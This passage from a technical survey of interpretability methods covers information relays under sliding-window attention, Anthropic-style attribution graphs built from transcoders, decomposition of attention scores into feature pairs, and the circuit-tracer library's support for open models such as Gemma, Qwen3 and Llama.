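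In this experiment, the code was never more than 767 tokens from the end of the prompt, a distance that two local layers can cover. All five models have many more than two layers, so a possible path existed even in the models that failed.

The evidence is behavioural, so a correct answer shows that some cached vectors still held usable information about the code, but not which tokens, layers or heads were involved. A wrong answer does not prove that the information was gone, because a vector can contain information that the model fails to use for this question.

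The reason for the differences between models is also unclear. Mistral and Muse Glimmer have sliding windows in their published designs, whereas the Llama and Qwen models in the test do not, so training with windows may encourage relays. But the models also differ in size, training data and numerical precision. The rolling cache also deleted the first tokens without keeping any sinks, which may have hurt the models trained with full attention. This deletion did not disable them completely, since four of the five models did well when the code was still in the cache and the gap was short. Repeating the experiment with four sink tokens would show how much of the difference comes from sinks.

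### Tracing a relay

Sliding-window attention removes edges from a circuit graph only if the graph has separate nodes for each token position. A graph with one node per head and one per MLP block keeps all its edges, because a head can still receive the output of any earlier component from nearby tokens. In a graph that separates positions, one token may still influence a distant one indirectly, even with no direct edge between them.

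Relays also make it harder to tell what a token's vector represents. In the hardest cases of the third secret-code experiment, the vectors that carried the code belonged to filler or other text that did not mention it. Researchers who label a feature by the word on which it is active could mislabel a code feature as a weather feature if the filler is about weather. They could catch this mistake by comparing prompts with identical filler but different codes.

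The mask also limits what heads in a local layer can do. A local head can attend to the previous token, or act as an induction head if the earlier occurrence of the current token is within the window, but it cannot attend directly to a name 5,000 tokens back. In Muse Glimmer, the local layers use rotary position encoding and the global layers have no position encoding of their own, so heads that depend on exact distance should be easier to learn in local layers. A long-distance induction circuit might therefore combine a local previous-token head with a global head that finds the match.

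Window size can affect when such global heads appear during training. Qiao and colleagues found that retrieval heads, which fetch information from far back in the context, formed later in models with larger windows. Their explanation is that a large window already covers most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so there is less pressure to learn long-range retrieval.

None of this shows up on short prompts. If a prompt has at most $W$ tokens, the mask removes nothing, and a local layer attends to every earlier token, as a global layer does. Wang and colleagues note that, for the same reason, a 4,096-token window saves no cache memory on prompts up to that length. Testing a window with the Mary prompt would require enough text between the names and the final "to" to put the names outside the window.

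Common benchmarks can be just as misleading. In tests by Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues, models with a 64-token window that included four sinks kept 99% of their average score on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. On grade-school mathematics problems, where the model has to write out a solution, the same window reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 75.6% to zero. A 512-token window raised it only to 41.7%.

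To locate a relay, researchers need to intervene on the vectors that might carry it. DeLise and Cromelin leave this to future work, and Yang proposes similar interventions without running them. The reach formula suggests one possible test. No local layer can attend across $W-1$ consecutive tokens, so information moving only through local layers must pass through at least one of them. Researchers could choose that many consecutive tokens between the fact and the question and replace their vectors at every layer with those from a prompt containing a different fact. Any remaining effect of the original fact must then have passed through a global layer.

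If the effect shrinks, researchers can patch smaller groups of tokens to find where the information travelled. Loos and Eberle's method of patching a cache one token at a time would work for the last step, if the relay does not spread the information over too many tokens.

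## Attribution graphs on models that combine these designs

Most open models combine several of these designs, so a tool that handles only one of them leaves much of the model unexplained. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic method that handles neurons, normalization and attention together. For one prompt and one predicted token, the method produces an attribution graph, which shows how the model's features influence one another and the output. These influences add up exactly because the method computes them in a simplified copy of the model.

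### A linear copy for one prompt

The first step is to replace every MLP with transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^k = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^k\, x^k), \qquad \hat m^{\,l} = \sum_{k\le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to l}\, a^k$$

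JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training also penalizes active features. An average token activates only 88 of 10 million features in an 18-layer research model and 235 of 30 million in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The copy with transcoders in place of MLPs is called the replacement model. It still computes attention and normalization as usual, so it is not yet linear. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make three further changes, each of which leaves something out:

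| Complication | Step | What the graph leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear or gated neurons | Replace MLPs with transcoder features | How the MLP's own weights produce its output |
| Normalization scale | Freeze it at the recorded value | Effects that act through the scale |
| Attention softmax | Freeze the attention patterns | Why heads attend where they do |
| Transcoder errors | Add the missing part of each MLP output as a constant | What caused the missing part |

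On this prompt, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. Only the features' thresholds are still nonlinear, so the input to a feature $t$ is a plain sum over earlier nodes:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

The nodes $s$ are features, token embeddings and error terms. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ sums the contributions of all routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4, and a head attends to its token with a weight of 0.5. The head's OV circuit maps the feature's decoder vector to a vector with a projection of 3 on the direction that a "Texas" feature reads, and the normalization before the head divides by 2. The edge weight is then 4 × 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 3. If a token embedding contributes 1 and an error node 0.5, the "Texas" feature's total input is 4.5, and the error node's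 0.5 is the only part that the graph leaves unexplained.

Replacing the MLP with a transcoder avoids having to divide credit between the two inputs of a gated neuron, but a single transcoder feature cannot always imitate such a neuron. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a feature applies its threshold to a sum, so if it is active on $x+y$ and $z+w$, it must also be active on $x+w$ or $z+y$. A SwiGLU neuron does not have this constraint. For example, if one word sets the gate value to 1 or −1 and another sets the linear input to 1 or −1, the activation is positive when the two signs match (0.73 or 0.27) and negative when they differ. A transcoder needs at least two features to respond in the same cases, one for each matching pair.

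In Haiku's arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues found many features for adding specific pairs of numbers, such as one ending in 6 and one ending in 9. They call these lookup-table features and attribute them to the constraint, which they say the model and the transcoder share. In a model with gated neurons, some of these features could come from the transcoder alone. A joint review by five organizations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, raises a related concern. Other research suggests that language models place numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry, but attribution graphs of the same task show lookup tables.

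Cross-layer features also shorten chains that normalization helps create. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a feature's share of the normalized vector shrinks unless later layers amplify it. Transcoders trained separately on each layer show this amplification as a series of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder used only features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the original model contains that chain, the graph misdescribes its mechanism.

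### Agreement with the original model

Error terms make the local copy exact by construction, so running the replacement model without them is the fairer test. With the largest transcoder, the 18-layer model's replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. The transcoder's normalized reconstruction error averaged 11.5%, and the reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7%. Such errors can compound because earlier errors change the input to each later layer.

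Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. On one example prompt, completeness was similar for the two kinds of transcoder, but the replacement score was not:

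| Transcoder, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Path length probably explains most of the difference. On another prompt, paths from the tokens to the output averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer one. Keeping 80% at each of 2.3 steps leaves 60%, and keeping 78% at each of 3.7 steps leaves 40%. A graph with few errors at each node can therefore still fail to trace most of the output back to the prompt.

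Error nodes can dominate the graph when the text is unusual. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. When Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", some features work out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

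In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good, but some of the agreement comes from the test's design. They kept attention patterns frozen during the interventions, so the predicted direct effects of one feature on another were almost certain to be confirmed, and only effects that pass through other features could reveal errors in the graph. They also often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values to change the model's output, because setting them to zero did too little.

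Ameisen and colleagues then made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model and compared the downstream responses. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Over more layers they agreed much less, particularly in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the normalization scales are frozen, so they cannot increase to dampen a change that lengthens the residual stream vector. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because transcoder errors compound over the same layers. Still, it suggests that freezing the scale is safer for attributing an existing output to its sources than for predicting how the model responds to a large intervention several layers later.

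### Why a head attends where it does

An attribution graph that freezes attention patterns can leave out the most important part of a computation. In the Mary example, the graph would show the name movers copying "Mary" but omit the S-inhibition heads that steer their attention. Ameisen and colleagues give a similar example with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that Haiku predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word.

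Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by dividing attention scores among pairs of features. If the stream at each position is a sum of feature directions $f$ with activations $a$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\,\sigma(x_i)\,\sigma(x_j)} \sum_{m,n} a_m a_n\, f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_n + \cdots$$

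Here $m$ runs over the features at the query position and $n$ over those at the key position, and the dots stand for terms with biases and reconstruction errors. Kamath and colleagues apply a linear version of normalization to the feature directions, which must be the frozen version for the terms to add up to the score. A model with QK-norm also needs its query and key scales frozen. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for one pair of tokens, so researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest.

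In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copy the name respond to query-key feature pairs with "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the key side. Kamath and colleagues suppressed these key-side features only where they entered the QK circuits of the relevant heads. Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. They had to change 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, so some of those other heads had probably been compensating.

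For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the earlier graph showed only that Haiku answered "B" because it had attended to option B. The feature pairs show that the heads attend to "correct answer" features. Moving these features to another option changed the answer. The graph could not show how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because error nodes blocked the path.

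Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. They found that some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and others did so when they clashed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "yes" to "no". Kamath and colleagues had expected Haiku to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question.

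To connect these explanations to the graph, researchers need to know which heads carry each edge, which is hard with transcoders because an edge can cover many layers. With 12 heads per layer, a route has 13 options at each layer (one head, or none), which makes 371,293 routes over five layers, before counting the choice of intermediate tokens. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge covers one layer and each head's share is easy to compute. But these edges run through the model's actual MLPs, whose effects are no longer linear. In a model with SwiGLU neurons, researchers would again have to divide a product between two inputs.

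A breakdown of the score also does not fully explain the attention pattern, because the softmax makes each token's attention weight depend on the other tokens' scores. A head may attend to "Sally" because another candidate scored low, and finding such cases still takes manual inspection. The ACC++ method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* accounts for this dependence. It splits each earlier component's output along the singular directions of a head's QK circuit, then removes the most influential pieces one at a time until the head's actual attention weight falls below a threshold.

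ACC++ needs no transcoder, so it introduces no reconstruction error, but it does not trace what caused an MLP to write one of these pieces. On the Mary task in GPT-2 Small, it showed that name mover head 9.9 receives different signals depending on which name comes first. When the right answer is the second name, several heads mark it as the second item in a pair. Otherwise the circuit relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

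### The method on open models

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public library for attribution graphs, initially covering Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the library in *circuit-tracer* and extend it to Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. By version 0.5.0, released in April 2026, the list of supported models in PyPI's *circuit-tracer* also included Gemma 3 and a gpt-oss model. All the listed models use RMSNorm, gated neurons and grouped-query attention.

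| Model | Transcoders available | Further complications |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Per-layer and cross-layer | None of those covered here |
| Gemma 2 2B | Per-layer and cross-layer | Output normalization, local layers |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer | QK-norm |
| gpt-oss-20b | Cross-layer | 128-token windows, learned sinks |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Per-layer, some cross-layer | Output normalization, QK-norm, local layers |

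Hanna and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on the Dallas question that Arora and colleagues put to Llama 3.1, and also found "Texas" features leading to the answer "Austin". When they multiplied these features by −4 and raised the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland to 10 times their original values, "Sacramento" became the top answer with 30% probability and "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%. This supports the role of the "Texas" features, although such large factors take the model far from the state in which the tool recorded its scales and attention patterns.

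Hanna and colleagues describe freezing attention patterns and normalization scales in general terms. They do not discuss separate rules for output normalization, grouped-query heads or local layers, but what each requires follows from the method's arithmetic.

Output normalization adds another per-token scale after each attention layer, and edges are linear only if the tool freezes this scale too. For an MLP, a transcoder can instead learn the output after normalization, so that it replaces both the neurons and the normalization. Each set of transcoders has a configuration file that specifies where they read and write, and researchers comparing two sets should check that both write at the same point.

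Grouped-query heads do not complicate the graph itself, but they do complicate tests of why one head attends to a token. In Qwen3, several query heads share each key, so changing a feature on the key side of a single head, as Kamath and colleagues did in Haiku, would require a separate copy of that key. QK-norm and learned sinks affect only the attention pattern, so a graph built with frozen patterns does not represent them.

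Local attention layers can make a graph misleading because each edge sums all routes through attention, including those that pass through several heads in turn. If local heads relay a fact from token to token without activating any transcoder feature on the way, the graph shows only a direct edge from the fact to the last token.

This problem rarely arises in current graphs because their prompts are short. The Dallas prompt, for example, has about ten tokens. The number of active features grows with prompt length, and PyPI lists a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes per graph. At 100 active features per token, a prompt would reach that limit at 75 tokens, which still fits well inside even a 128-token window.

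First tokens need special treatment here too. According to its release notes, Decode Research's *circuit-tracer* library ignores the special token at the start of a prompt to avoid artifacts. For Gemma 3's instruction-tuned models, it has to set the errors of the first four tokens to zero because the transcoders were never trained on those tokens.

### Newer extensions and missing comparisons

The library continues to expand to newer models. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B* dates Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3 to December 2025, and a library release a month later added support for them. That release also added a second way to load models, based on the NNsight library, which works with architectures that TransformerLens does not cover. Researchers still have to train transcoders for each new model, and the list of models for version 0.5.0 includes none with parallel blocks or latent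 attention.

A team at Fudan University has extended attribution graphs to attention. Its "complete replacement models", presented in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, substitute interpretable units for both attention and MLPs, so one graph can include both without sending edges back through the gated neurons. The models are available for Qwen3-1.7B. According to Neuronpedia, selecting an attention node shows the pairs of query and key features that explain where it attends. Kamath and colleagues had tried replacing attention layers in Anthropic's models but set the idea aside because errors built up from layer to layer, so the share of error nodes is the first thing to check in these graphs.

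There is little evidence on whether attribution graphs work better on some architectures than on others. The closest comparison is in a review by Lindsey and colleagues, who tested several kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, cross-layer transcoders beat per-layer ones, and transcoders with lower reconstruction error tended to have higher replacement scores. Advice on choosing a transcoder therefore seems to carry over from GPT-2's LayerNorm and GELU to Llama's RMSNorm and SwiGLU. The comparison ranks transcoders within each model, so it does not show which model's graphs explain more.

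The same review shows why matching outputs are a poor substitute for such a comparison. Further training reduced the divergence between the predictions of a GPT-2 replacement model and those of the original from 0.33 to 0.20. However, the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, so the graphs explained slightly less.

Software errors can also look like differences between architectures. In January 2026, Decode Research fixed a bug that had inflated the error nodes for transcoders with an added linear connection from input to output. The bug affected graphs of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 made with such transcoders. Anyone who compared these graphs with those of Gemma 2 or Qwen3 before the fix could have attributed the inflated error nodes to the models' architecture.

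ACC++ reports results for three architectures, but for attention signals rather than transcoder graphs. On the Mary task, short descriptions generated by a language model fitted significantly better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. This order is consistent with newer designs being harder to interpret, but Gemma is also more than ten times larger than the other two models, and all three had different training data.

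None of these studies compares attribution graphs between models that differ only in architecture. Comparing the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm to their fine-tuned controls would be an easy place to start. If frozen scales cause the mismatch in response size that Ameisen and colleagues observed, the mismatch should be much smaller in the models without LayerNorm, which have no scales to freeze.
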